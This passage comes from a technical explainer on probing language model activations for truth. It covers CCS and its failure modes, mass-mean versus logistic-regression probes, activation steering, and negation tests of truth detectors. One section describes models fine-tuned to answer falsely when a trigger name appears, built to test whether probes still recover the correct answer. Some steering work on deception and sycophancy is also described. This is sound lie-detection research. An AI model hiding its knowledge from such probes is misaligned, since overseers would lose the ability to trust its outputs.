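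His most damaging result is that trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss on new questions than a probe that always outputs 0.4, whose loss is (0.4 − 0.6)² + 0.4² = 0.20. The trained probes often gave both versions of a question a probability near 1, or both a probability near 0. Their predictions could still be right, because a prediction depends only on which version gets the higher probability. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a probe has found a feature that behaves consistently under negation. Burns replied that he sees CCS as a way of sorting statements into two groups, and that accuracy matters more than the loss.

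Roger also found that CCS on GPT-J's last layer did much worse when the prompt ended with a remark such as "That's right!". Logistic regression was unaffected, and CCS did better on activations from eight layers earlier. He suggests that the last layer mainly holds information needed to predict the next token, which may have little to do with the answer after such a remark.

### Any feature can reach the lowest loss

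Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would satisfy the consistency condition. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss itself gives no reason to expect this. Take any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question contains the letter z. Let h be 1 for questions that have the feature and 0 for the others, and consider a probe with

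p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

The two parts of its loss are

- consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0
- confidence: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0

The loss can't be negative, so this probe is optimal. Its prediction is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h. The probe therefore predicts yes for every question with a z in it, and its loss is as low as that of a probe that is always right.

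The second theorem extends this to probes that aren't perfectly confident. It uses a corrected confidence loss, because the original counts a probability near 0 as confident but not one near 1. The corrected loss is the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Given any probe, we can replace both probabilities p with 1 − p on every question where its answer differs from the feature h. This changes only the sign of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1, which the consistency term squares, and only the order of the four numbers in the confidence term, so both terms keep their values. The new probe therefore has the same loss as the old one, and its answers match h.

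The theorems don't guarantee that a linear probe can express every such feature, or that training would find it. For example, if a model's activations contain no trace of the letter z, no linear probe can detect it in new questions. This limit rules out few features on a small training set, because a probe with more weights than examples can fit almost any labelling, which may explain the overconfident mistakes that Roger saw. On larger sets, the feature CCS finds depends on which features are prominent in the activations, and this has to be tested by experiment.

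### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues added irrelevant features to the prompts to see whether CCS would find them. In one experiment, they used film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Each contrast pair contained the same review twice, once with the claim that it was positive and once with the claim that it was negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to the other half.

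The unsupervised methods classified the reviews' sentiment well without the extra words, but their accuracy fell to chance when the words were added. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead predicted with 100% accuracy whether the added word was "Banana" or "Shed". A probe trained with labels could still classify sentiment, so the activations still contained that information.

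It isn't obvious how this can happen, because both versions in a pair end with the same extra word. A probe that simply detected "Banana" would give both the same probability and have a high consistency loss. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that a model may have a separate direction for a combination of two features. Suppose activations along one direction are

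- 1 if the prompt says "positive" and ends in "Banana", or says "negative" and ends in "Shed"
- −1 otherwise

The two versions in each pair then have opposite values, as the loss requires, and the probe's answer depends only on the extra word. Subtracting the mean of each side doesn't remove this direction, because the values on each side already average to zero. Correctness is the same kind of combination, since a claim is correct when the word it uses, "positive" or "negative", matches the review's sentiment. Both combinations therefore satisfy the loss equally well.

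Real texts are unlikely to end in "Banana" or "Shed", but they often contain opinions. In a second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then randomly inserted either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may be detecting whether the word in Alice's sentence matches the word in the claim, rather than tracking an opinion.

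In a third experiment, the prompts asked for the topic of a text without stating Alice's answer. Their examples showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer, though they remained accurate on other topics. Two other unsupervised methods were accurate on both companies and other topics. Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect in three other models.

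These experiments bear on Burns's hope that researchers could list a model's truth-like features and pick the right one. In his essay, he expected a model to represent only a few, such as what is true and what people would say. Farquhar and colleagues expect many more, because predicting text from the internet requires a model to represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Any coherent set of beliefs passes a negation test, whoever holds it. Adding more rules of logic to the loss wouldn't obviously help, since coherent beliefs could satisfy those too.

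### Why a simpler method does nearly as well

CCS uses contrast pairs and a loss. Burns and colleagues also tested a method that keeps the pairs but drops the loss. It subtracts the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation for each question and finds the top principal component, the direction along which these differences vary most. It then answers each question according to which side of zero its difference falls on along that direction. This method reached 70.1% accuracy, only 1.1 points below CCS (see the earlier table). Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also agreed on individual questions more often than their accuracies would predict.

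They concluded that the consistency condition does little. Laurito and colleagues show why the two methods are more alike than they seem. Let a and b be the scores of the "Yes" and "No" versions along some direction. Both average zero after the means have been subtracted, so the variance of their difference is

average of a² + average of b² − 2 × average of ab

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero (confidence), and the last adds to the total when a and b have opposite signs (consistency). A pair with scores of 2 and −2 contributes 16 to the average, while 2 and 2 contributes nothing and 0.1 and −0.1 contributes only 0.04. The top principal component therefore favours the same two properties as CCS. Both methods favour whatever differs most strongly within the pairs, and nothing in either is specific to truth.

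### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distracting features before training the probe. Their method, cluster normalisation, first averages the two activations in each pair. If truth adds 1 to one version and −1 to the other, it cancels out in the average, while the effect of a word that occurs in both, such as "Banana", remains. The method then groups pairs with similar averages. Within each group, it subtracts the mean "Yes" activation from the "Yes" activations and the mean "No" activation from the "No" activations, then rescales both sets.

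Ideally, all the "Banana" pairs end up in one group and all the "Shed" pairs in another. The combined feature from the last example is then 1 for every "positive" version in the "Banana" group, so subtracting the group's mean removes it.

These are the accuracies for film reviews with the model Mistral-7B:

| Method | Random words | Random words, cluster normalised | Alice's opinion | Alice's opinion, cluster normalised |
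| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Top principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Probes trained with labels reached 0.94 with the random words and 0.85 with Alice's opinion, so the repair recovered much but not all of the loss. The original problem was also milder than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. In Mistral-7B, Alice's opinion brought most CCS probes close to chance, but only a few learned to predict her opinion.

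Cluster normalisation didn't reduce the effect of prompt wording. On a set of true and false claims, the top principal component scored 0.66 with a plain question and 0.79 when the prompt introduced a careful Professor Smith who avoids common myths. Both scores were the same with and without normalisation. A supervised probe scored 0.81 with either prompt. The answers were therefore equally easy to decode with labels, and the wording seems to have changed how prominent they were in the activations. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

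### Consistency as an eigenvalue problem

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) examined what each part of the CCS loss contributes. They trained probes on Llama-2-7B with five datasets on which CCS works well. Average accuracy was between 81% and 100% with only the confidence loss, and between 60% and 70% with only the consistency loss. Ruling out the trivial solution of answering 0.5 to everything didn't fix the low accuracy, which was then between 58% and 74% on average.

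The reason is that consistency is easy to achieve along a direction in which the activations barely vary. All the scores are then close to zero, so all the probabilities are close to 0.5 and each pair of probabilities adds up to almost exactly 1. The confidence loss steers the probe toward directions with more variation, even when the feature of interest varies less than some other feature. Schouten and Bloem argue for relative consistency, which means that the sum of the two scores in a pair should be small compared with the scores themselves.

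One version of their method looks for the direction of length 1 that minimises

Σ [(a + b)² − a² − b²] = 2 Σ ab

where the sum runs over all pairs, and a and b are again the two scores. The result is most negative when the scores are large and opposite. This is an eigenvalue problem, which standard software solves exactly. The solutions are a set of perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, and each has an eigenvalue equal to the sum above for that direction. Unlike CCS, the method has no random starting weights, so it always gives the same answer.

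The new method was about as accurate as CCS on datasets where CCS was reliable. It scored 82% on a dataset of logical inferences, where CCS ranged from 49% to 90% depending on its starting weights. It also sometimes did much better than the top principal component. When Schouten and Bloem used the activation at the full stop after the answer, the top component scored 53% on Amazon reviews, while CCS and the new method both scored 93%, so the contrast pairs alone are not always enough. Fry, Fallows and colleagues had earlier proposed another loss in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*. At one setting it gives probes very similar to those of CCS, and at another it gives possibly better ones.

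If one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, the pairs probably differ in a single feature. Several eigenvalues of similar size mean that the pairs differ in more than one way, which was the pattern on the datasets where CCS was unreliable.

One of those datasets was COPA, which Burns and colleagues had also used. The task is to choose which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of another. The top-ranked direction predicted the right answer only 53% of the time. When Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme scores, they found that the direction separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones. For instance, the options after "The host served dinner to his guests" were that the guests were gracious and that they went hungry. Nobody had planted this distraction in the dataset. The second-ranked direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly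 more than the best CCS probe. The method found both directions without labels, but Schouten and Bloem needed labels to tell which one was related to the right answer.

### When the model has learned to answer falsely

The misleading prefix was a poor test of whether CCS works when a model's output is false. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a better test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". For example, with "Bob" in the prompt, the models were trained to label a sum as correct if its first digit was one too high.

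They trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, where the model's output follows Bob's errors. The score is the share of the gap that a probe recovers between two reference points:

(AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts sets the floor, with an average AUROC of 0.53. A probe trained to predict the correct answers in Alice's prompts sets the ceiling, at 0.87. CCS recovered 54% of the gap, as did the top principal component, while logistic regression on the same contrast pairs recovered 75%. CCS therefore found a direction that partly tracks the correct answer even when the model outputs something else, though training with labels worked better.

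Mallen and colleagues also trained the unsupervised methods on Alice's and Bob's questions together, which they describe as the intended use. The share fell to 0.15 for CCS and 0.36 for the top principal component, even though the researchers used correct labels to choose the sign. A likely reason is that the training data now contained two sets of answers, both consistent under negation, and nothing in the loss favours the true set. Training only on Alice's prompts avoids this, but it requires knowing which prompts the model answers truthfully. Anyone who can check that on easy questions also has labels for them, and a supervised probe trained on those questions did better than CCS on this test.

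## Why use the difference between two averages instead of a fitted classifier?

With labeled data, a researcher can find a direction without fitting a classifier by averaging the activations of each class and subtracting one average from the other. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, called a classifier built this way a mass-mean probe and tested it on true and false statements in three LLaMA-2 language models. In the two larger models, it was about as accurate as logistic regression. In the 13-billion-parameter model, shifting activations along the mass-mean direction also changed the answers far more than shifting them along the logistic regression direction.

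Surprisingly, the difference between two averages can do better than a fitted classifier at some things, even though it is a cruder method. A likely reason is that the best direction for reading a property from an activation can differ from the direction along which the network writes it.

### The plain form and the corrected form

If μ⁺ is the mean activation of the positive examples and μ⁻ the mean activation of the negative ones, the mass-mean direction is

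θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

For an activation x, the plain probe computes the probability of "true" as σ(θ·x), where σ is the sigmoid function from logistic regression. Marks and Tegmark first subtract the overall mean from every activation, so the probe needs no bias and predicts "true" when θ·x is above zero.

The plain form takes no account of how activations vary within each class. A second form corrects for this with the within-class covariance matrix Σ. To compute it, subtract from each activation the mean of its own class. The diagonal of Σ then holds the variance of each entry, and the other cells hold the covariance of each pair of entries. The corrected probe is

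σ(θ·Σ⁻¹x)

so its weights are Σ⁻¹θ. This is the linear discriminant that Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936. Of all directions, it gives the largest variance between the classes relative to the variance within them. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression with unlimited data finds the same direction if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. They used the corrected form only when the test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements, because Σ may be different elsewhere.

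### A direction that writes truth but reads it badly

Suppose a network's activations have two entries and are always equal to

y(1, 0) + z(3, 3)

Here y is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and z is an unrelated feature, such as whether the statement is about Europe. It is 1 or −1 equally often for true and false statements. There are four possible activations:

| Statement | z | Activation | First entry | First entry minus second |
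| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 1 | (4, 3) | 4 | 1 |
| True | −1 | (−2, −3) | −2 | 1 |
| False | 1 | (2, 3) | 2 | −1 |
| False | −1 | (−4, −3) | −4 | −1 |

The true statements have a mean of (1, 0) and the false ones a mean of (−1, 0). The difference is (2, 0), so the mass-mean direction points along (1, 0), which is exactly the direction in which the network encodes truth. But a probe that thresholds the first entry at zero classifies only two of the four statements correctly, because that entry also contains 3z, which outweighs y.

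The direction (1, −1) cancels z and gets all four right. It is also the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest possible gap between the classes. Logistic regression converges to this direction on separable data if nothing penalises large weights.

Fisher's discriminant connects the two directions. Within each class, the activations vary only along (3, 3), so all four entries of Σ are 9 and the matrix has no inverse. Adding a positive number λ to the diagonal makes it invertible, and the discriminant's weights are then proportional to (9 + λ, −9). Their direction is close to (1, −1) when λ is small and turns toward (1, 0) as λ grows.

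The choice of direction matters when a researcher edits activations. Adding (2, 0) to the false statement (2, 3) gives (4, 3), the true statement with the same z. Adding (1, −1) instead gives (3, 2). The maximum-margin classifier gives both results the same score, but (3, 2) equals 1(1, 0) + ⅔(3, 3), so the second edit also changes z from 1 to ⅔, a value that never occurs in the data.

The mass-mean direction is correct here only because z is independent of truth. If z had the same sign as y three quarters of the time, the class means would be (2.5, 1.5) and (−2.5, −1.5), and their difference would mix the two features. The direction (1, −1) would still ignore z. A mean difference is therefore more vulnerable than a fitted classifier to other features correlated with the label.

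### Filters and patterns in neuroimaging

Neuroscientists had already run into this problem when they trained linear classifiers to decode brain activity. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues give an example with two measurement channels. The first records a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. The best decoder subtracts the second channel from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Someone who took a large weight as a sign of brain activity would wrongly conclude that the second channel contains the brain signal. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place.

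In another example, the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. This raises the correlation between its score and the label to 0.92, from 0.83 for the informative channel alone.

Haufe and colleagues call the decoder's weights a filter and the way the signal appears across the channels a pattern. A filter w can be converted to a pattern a using the covariance Σ_x of all the data:

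a ∝ Σ_x w

In the example with truth and z, the rows of Σ_x are (10, 9) and (9, 9). Multiplying Σ_x by the filter (1, −1) gives (1, 0), the direction along which the network writes truth. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show that this conversion from filter to pattern always turns Fisher's discriminant into the mean difference. Neuroscientists still use the conversion, for instance in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*.

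### When the averages coincide

The mean difference also determines whether a linear probe can work at all. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that every class has the same mean activation if and only if no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant prediction, under any loss that is convex in the probe's scores, such as cross-entropy. A constant prediction gives every example the same probabilities. The theorem assumes that every class has a nonzero probability and that the activations have a finite mean.

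One half of the proof assumes that all classes have the same mean activation. Because the probe is linear, its average score over a class equals its score on the class's mean activation, so every class has the same average score. With a convex loss, the probe's average loss over a class is at least the loss at that average score. Predicting this score for every example therefore does at least as well as the probe.

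The other half shows that unequal means always leave something for a probe to find. For two classes, start a logistic regression with zero weights and the best possible bias. It then gives every example the probability π, the share of positive examples. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is the average of (π − label) times the activation, which works out as

π(1 − π)(μ⁻ − μ⁺)

Unless the means are equal, the gradient isn't zero, and a small step against it lowers the loss. That step is in the direction μ⁺ − μ⁻, so logistic regression that starts this way begins in the mass-mean direction and turns away from it only as it learns to cancel other variation.

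The theorem explains why, in the previous section, removing the direction between the means of true and false statements reduced both CCS and supervised probes to about 50% accuracy. In the two-entry example, removing the first entry leaves only 3z, which carries no information about truth. Removing the direction (1, −1) instead would leave the two classes with different means, so a new probe could still beat a constant prediction.

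The theorem is about convex losses, so it doesn't rule out accuracy above the baseline. Suppose one class has the values 1, 1 and −2, and the other has −1, −1 and 2. Both means are zero, yet a threshold at zero classifies four of the six values correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AUROC. It adds that a nonlinear classifier may still recover the label, and that class means that are equal in one sample may differ in new data.

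### The LLaMA-2 datasets

Marks and Tegmark wanted to know whether language models have one representation of truth that applies to different topics and sentence structures. They wrote sets of simple, uncontroversial statements, each with a fixed template:

- cities, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", with a second set that adds "not"
- translations, such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", also with a negated set
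- 1,980 comparisons of the form "x is larger than y", and 1,980 with "smaller"
- 1,500 pairs of city statements joined by "and", and 1,500 joined by "or"

They also tested the probes on three sets of statements from earlier research, which were more varied and included some ambiguous statements. In the cities set, each country appears about as often in false statements as in true ones, so a probe can't succeed by learning that statements ending in "China" are usually false.

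Negated statements help separate truth from probability. The correlation between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text was 0.85 for the plain city statements but −0.63 for the negated ones, because the model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". As a further control, Marks and Tegmark made "likely", a set of 10,000 nonfactual passages that each end in either the most probable or the 100th most probable next token, according to an earlier LLaMA model.

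### Finding the activations to probe

Marks and Tegmark chose which activations to study by patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They gave the model two labelled examples, followed by the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and had it complete the label. They ran the prompt again with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and saved the activations. They then reran the Chicago prompt, replacing one activation at a time with its saved counterpart, and recorded how much each replacement favoured "TRUE" over "FALSE".

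Three groups of activations had a large effect. One was at the name of the city and probably represented the city. Another was at the end of the prompt and encoded the model's answer. The third was at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, and Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that it stored whether the statement was true. They trained their probes on activations at the full stop, in the latest layer of this group (layer 15 in the 13B model). In the 70B model, this group appeared for cities but not for translations.

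In plots of these activations along their top two principal components, true and false statements separated clearly in the larger models, but not always in the same direction. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in the 13B model but in the same direction in the 70B model. Statements about cities and their negations separated in opposite directions in the early layers of the 13B model, then in perpendicular directions, and finally in the same direction in later layers.

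Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like a close association between two words. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so this feature correlates with truth in the plain statements and with falsehood in the negated ones. If a researcher trains a mass-mean probe on both sets together, the feature's contributions to the mean difference tend to cancel.

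### Transfer between datasets

The probes often worked on statements very unlike their training data. After training on number comparisons of both kinds, every type of probe was more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations in the 13B and 70B models. Mass-mean probes did worse than logistic regression and CCS in the 7B model but about as well in the larger two.

Training on opposites improved transfer, as the cancellation argument predicts. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data helped mostly with negated statements about translations, so the probe may just have needed examples of "not". That can't explain why adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, since neither set looks much like the other datasets.

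Probes trained on the "likely" set did badly overall. They were accurate on the plain translations, where the correlation between truth and probability was 0.95, but worse than chance on datasets where improbable statements tended to be true. The truth probes therefore weren't just detecting probable text. But the datasets can't distinguish truth from closely related properties, such as being commonly believed.

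### Making the model treat false statements as true

Marks and Tegmark then used the probes' directions to intervene on the model's activations. They gave the model two labelled translation statements and a third one to label. While the model processed the third, they changed the group of activations that seemed to store truth, adding the probe's direction if the statement was false and subtracting it if the statement was true. The two labels were the only information in the prompt about which statements were true, and none of the probes had been trained on translations.

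If D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the normalised indirect effect for false statements is

(D for edited false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means the edit changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it did true ones. The effect for true statements is defined the same way in reverse.

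| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | Logistic regression | .13 | .19 | .55 | .99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | .77 | .90 | .58 | .89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | .33 | .52 | .61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | .85 | .97 | .81 | .95 |
| Larger than | Logistic regression | .28 | .27 | .61 | .96 |
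| Larger than | Mass-mean | .71 | .79 | .67 | 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | Logistic regression | .07 | .13 | .54 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller than | Mass-mean | .26 | .53 | .66 | 1.03 |
| Likely text | Logistic regression | .05 | .08 | .18 | .46 |
| Likely text | Mass-mean | .70 | .54 | .68 | .27 |

In the 13B model, every mass-mean direction had a much larger effect than logistic regression trained on the same data, even though the truth probes classified the translations about equally well. Mass-mean also had larger effects than CCS. In the 70B model, the differences were mostly small. Logistic regression was slightly better at making the model treat true statements as false when it was trained on statements about cities, with or without their negations.

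Some of the gap in the 13B model may come from differences in the size of the edits. Marks and Tegmark scaled each edit to raise the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. For a mass-mean probe, this edit is the full mean difference, while for any other linear probe it is the projection of that difference onto the probe's direction, which is shorter. In the two-entry example, the lengths are 2 and about 1.4, and they would differ much more if the directions were nearly perpendicular. The table therefore doesn't show how the directions compare when the edits are equally large.

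Accuracy was also a poor guide to the size of the effect. Adding "smaller than" statements made the mass-mean probe more accurate on translations but reduced its effect in the 13B model from .71 and .79 to .26 and .53. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising but didn't explain it.

### Why does the "likely" direction steer so well?

They also could not explain why the mass-mean direction from the "likely" set had effects of .70 and .54 in the 13B model, even though it is a poor classifier of truth in general. The two-entry example shows that a direction can contain a large component of truth and still classify badly, because other features add too much variation along it. But that example used truth labels to find the direction, whereas the "likely" labels have nothing to do with facts.

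Marks and Tegmark point to the strong correlation between truth and probability in the translations. They tested interventions only on those statements, so making a statement seem more probable to the model might have been enough to change how the model labeled it. That explanation doesn't account for why logistic regression on the same "likely" data had effects of only .05 and .08, unless its edits were much shorter.

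A blog post from EleutherAI, a research group, offers a more general reason to use mean differences for steering. Suppose the network reads a concept with some unknown weights β, and the researcher's labels match that concept imperfectly. The post assumes only that the network's linear score would predict these labels better than a constant. It then proves that

β·(μ⁺ − μ⁻) > 0

so adding the mean difference always raises the network's score. For every other edit direction, there are some possible weights β for which the edit would lower it. If β were known, the most efficient edit would be along β itself. In the two-entry example, if the later layers read truth with the weights (1, −1), an edit along (1, −1) would change their score about 41% more than an equally long edit along (1, 0). The mean difference is the safest choice when β is unknown, but it isn't always the strongest.

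This could apply to the "likely" direction if the score that LLaMA-2 uses for truth also helps separate probable endings from improbable ones. Nobody has shown that it does. The theorem also guarantees only that the score will rise, not by how much, so the size of the effect is still unexplained.

### Comparisons since 2023

Sadeghi and Becker compared the steering effects of different directions at the same level of disruption, measured by how much each edit changed a model's next-word predictions on unrelated text. They also tested a range of directions between Fisher's discriminant and the mean difference by adding different amounts λ to the diagonal of Σ, as in the two-entry example. The models were LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and the concepts were truthfulness and sentiment.

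In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. For truthfulness, a direction near the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. Weaker edits therefore can't be the only reason the best directions for probing and steering differ.

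For sentiment, however, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two steered 27% to 56% better. Most of this advantage disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the difference between two averages (the mass-mean direction) with logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Logistic regression was slightly better at detecting high-stakes conversations in new data, with an AUROC of 0.774 against 0.737. But when they steered the model with an edit twice the usual size, the mass-mean direction had a larger effect on its judgement of a conversation, 1.34 compared with 0.32 for logistic regression. Results for deception followed the same pattern.

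For sycophancy, the mass-mean probe detected best, but a version of logistic regression that learns which tokens to focus on steered better. This reversal may come from the data. The sycophantic and candid replies differed mainly in their last word, but Bajwa and Poesio steered with a mass-mean direction averaged over the whole reply, never with the last-word direction that had worked best for detection. In new conversations about deception or high stakes, steering also had little effect on what the model wrote, even when it changed how the model judged a transcript.

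The mean difference can detect a concept as well as a fitted classifier. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for detecting and steering hundreds of concepts in two Gemma 2 models, with only 144 training examples per concept. Mean differences were among the best methods for detection, even though the test set included deliberately misleading examples. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any method that edits activations.

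Sometimes the choice barely matters because both methods give nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that for compassion, the directions from logistic regression and the mean difference had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model, where 1 means identical directions. For honesty in the Qwen model, where the classes overlapped more, the similarity was 0.80.

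### Other properties and uses

Researchers have used mass-mean probes for sentence plausibility and political orientation as well as truth. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* applied them to 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. The researchers chose this method because it has so little capacity to learn a task by itself. A mass-mean probe still uses labels, but only to group the activations it averages, so it can't adjust its weights to fit individual examples.

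Contrastive activation addition steers a model with the same direction. It averages the differences between activations for matched pairs of texts, one of which shows a behaviour such as sycophancy, and adds the result to the model's activations as it writes. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested whether the direction itself matters. The steering vectors had an average effect of 0.124 on the study's measure, while three sets of control vectors had almost none. The first set matched the steering vectors in length, the second came from the same examples with shuffled labels, and the third disrupted unrelated text as much as the steering vectors did.

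But the average may depend on the kind of text. Adarsh and colleagues computed the difference between a model's activations for true and false completions of the same statement, with and without relevant context. In early layers, the two differences were almost perpendicular. They became more similar in the middle layers but never fully aligned, and the difference with context was usually longer. A direction averaged over bare statements may therefore work less well when the model is also given a document.

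## Does the probe track the property or something that goes with it?

A probe that is too simple to learn a task by itself can still track the wrong property. Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements. People repeat true statements more often, so 95% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones sound familiar. A probe that detects only familiarity would label 1,900 of the 2,000 correctly.

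A probe that tracks familiarity instead of truth loses accuracy only on statements that are familiar but false, such as popular myths, or true but unfamiliar, such as obscure facts. Testing it on randomly held-out statements doesn't expose the problem, because true statements tend to be the familiar ones there too. Control tasks don't expose it either, because the probe hasn't memorised anything and the network may compute familiarity.

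| Test statements | True ones that sound familiar | False ones that sound familiar | Accuracy of a familiarity probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same source as the training data | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Familiarity unrelated to truth | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mostly myths and obscure facts | 5% | 95% | 5% |

A probe can rely on familiarity even if the activations also contain information about truth. Suppose familiarity predicts the label with 95% accuracy, while truth can be read directly with only 90% accuracy. If the two clues make independent errors, the best weighted sum gives familiarity a weight of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, and truth a weight of ln(0.90/0.10), or about 2.2. Familiarity then determines the answer whenever they disagree, so the probe gives the same answers as one that ignores truth. If its accuracy drops to chance on the second test set, that shows what the probe relied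 on, but not that the network lacks a representation of truth.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Adding "not" to a statement is a simple way to break such a link, because it reverses the statement's truth without changing its subject matter. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, used negation to test a truth detector that Azaria and Mitchell had published earlier that year. They rebuilt the detector for a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Its probes were small nonlinear neural networks with three hidden layers.

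Each probe was trained on statements about several topics and tested on another topic. This is a stricter test than a random split, and the probes did fairly well on it. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", about half of which were true.

| Layer (of 60) | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after more training | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, after more training |
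| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

Five of the six scores on negated statements were below chance. The extra training included negated statements on the other topic and the affirmative versions of the test statements, but it raised accuracy to only 53–63%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that goes with truth in the training data but not in general.

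CCS probes, which use no labels, reached a low loss when trained on pairs of statements and their negations, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, a probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it had simply learned to detect negation.

More varied training data might fix these failures, but Levinstein and Herrmann also raise a conceptual objection. A researcher can only train and test a probe on statements that people can label with confidence. On such statements, "true" may coincide with "true and easily verified online", "commonly believed" or "accepted by the scientific community", so a probe that tracks any of these properties would get an excellent score. Often, nobody can label the claims that might distinguish these properties from truth, such as the claim that a higher minimum wage increases unemployment.

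Label errors make it harder to tell whether a probe tracks truth or common belief. One of the datasets includes the claim that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but not clearly true. If the dataset labels it true, a probe that tracks common belief is scored as correct, while one that tracks truth more closely is scored as wrong.

Some rival properties are easier to test for than others. People can confidently label popular myths as false, so a researcher can use them to test whether a probe tracks truth or common belief. Separating truth from what experts accept is much harder, because the labels usually come from experts.

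### A second direction that flips with negation

A probe that had learned something irrelevant to negated statements should score about 50% on a yes-or-no task, but this one scored 37%. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) propose that language models have two directions related to truth, one of which reverses when a statement contains "not". This reversal would explain a score below 50%.

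In their formula, the activation for a statement is approximately

a = μ + τt_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements of that kind on that topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does the same when a statement is affirmative, but negation reverses it, so among negated statements it points toward the false ones.

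For affirmative statements, the formula reduces to μ + τ(t_G + t_P). A mass-mean probe trained only on these will therefore find the direction t_G + t_P. For negated statements, the activation is μ + τ(t_G − t_P), and its score along the probe's direction, after subtracting the mean, is

τ(t_G − t_P)·(t_G + t_P) = τ(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

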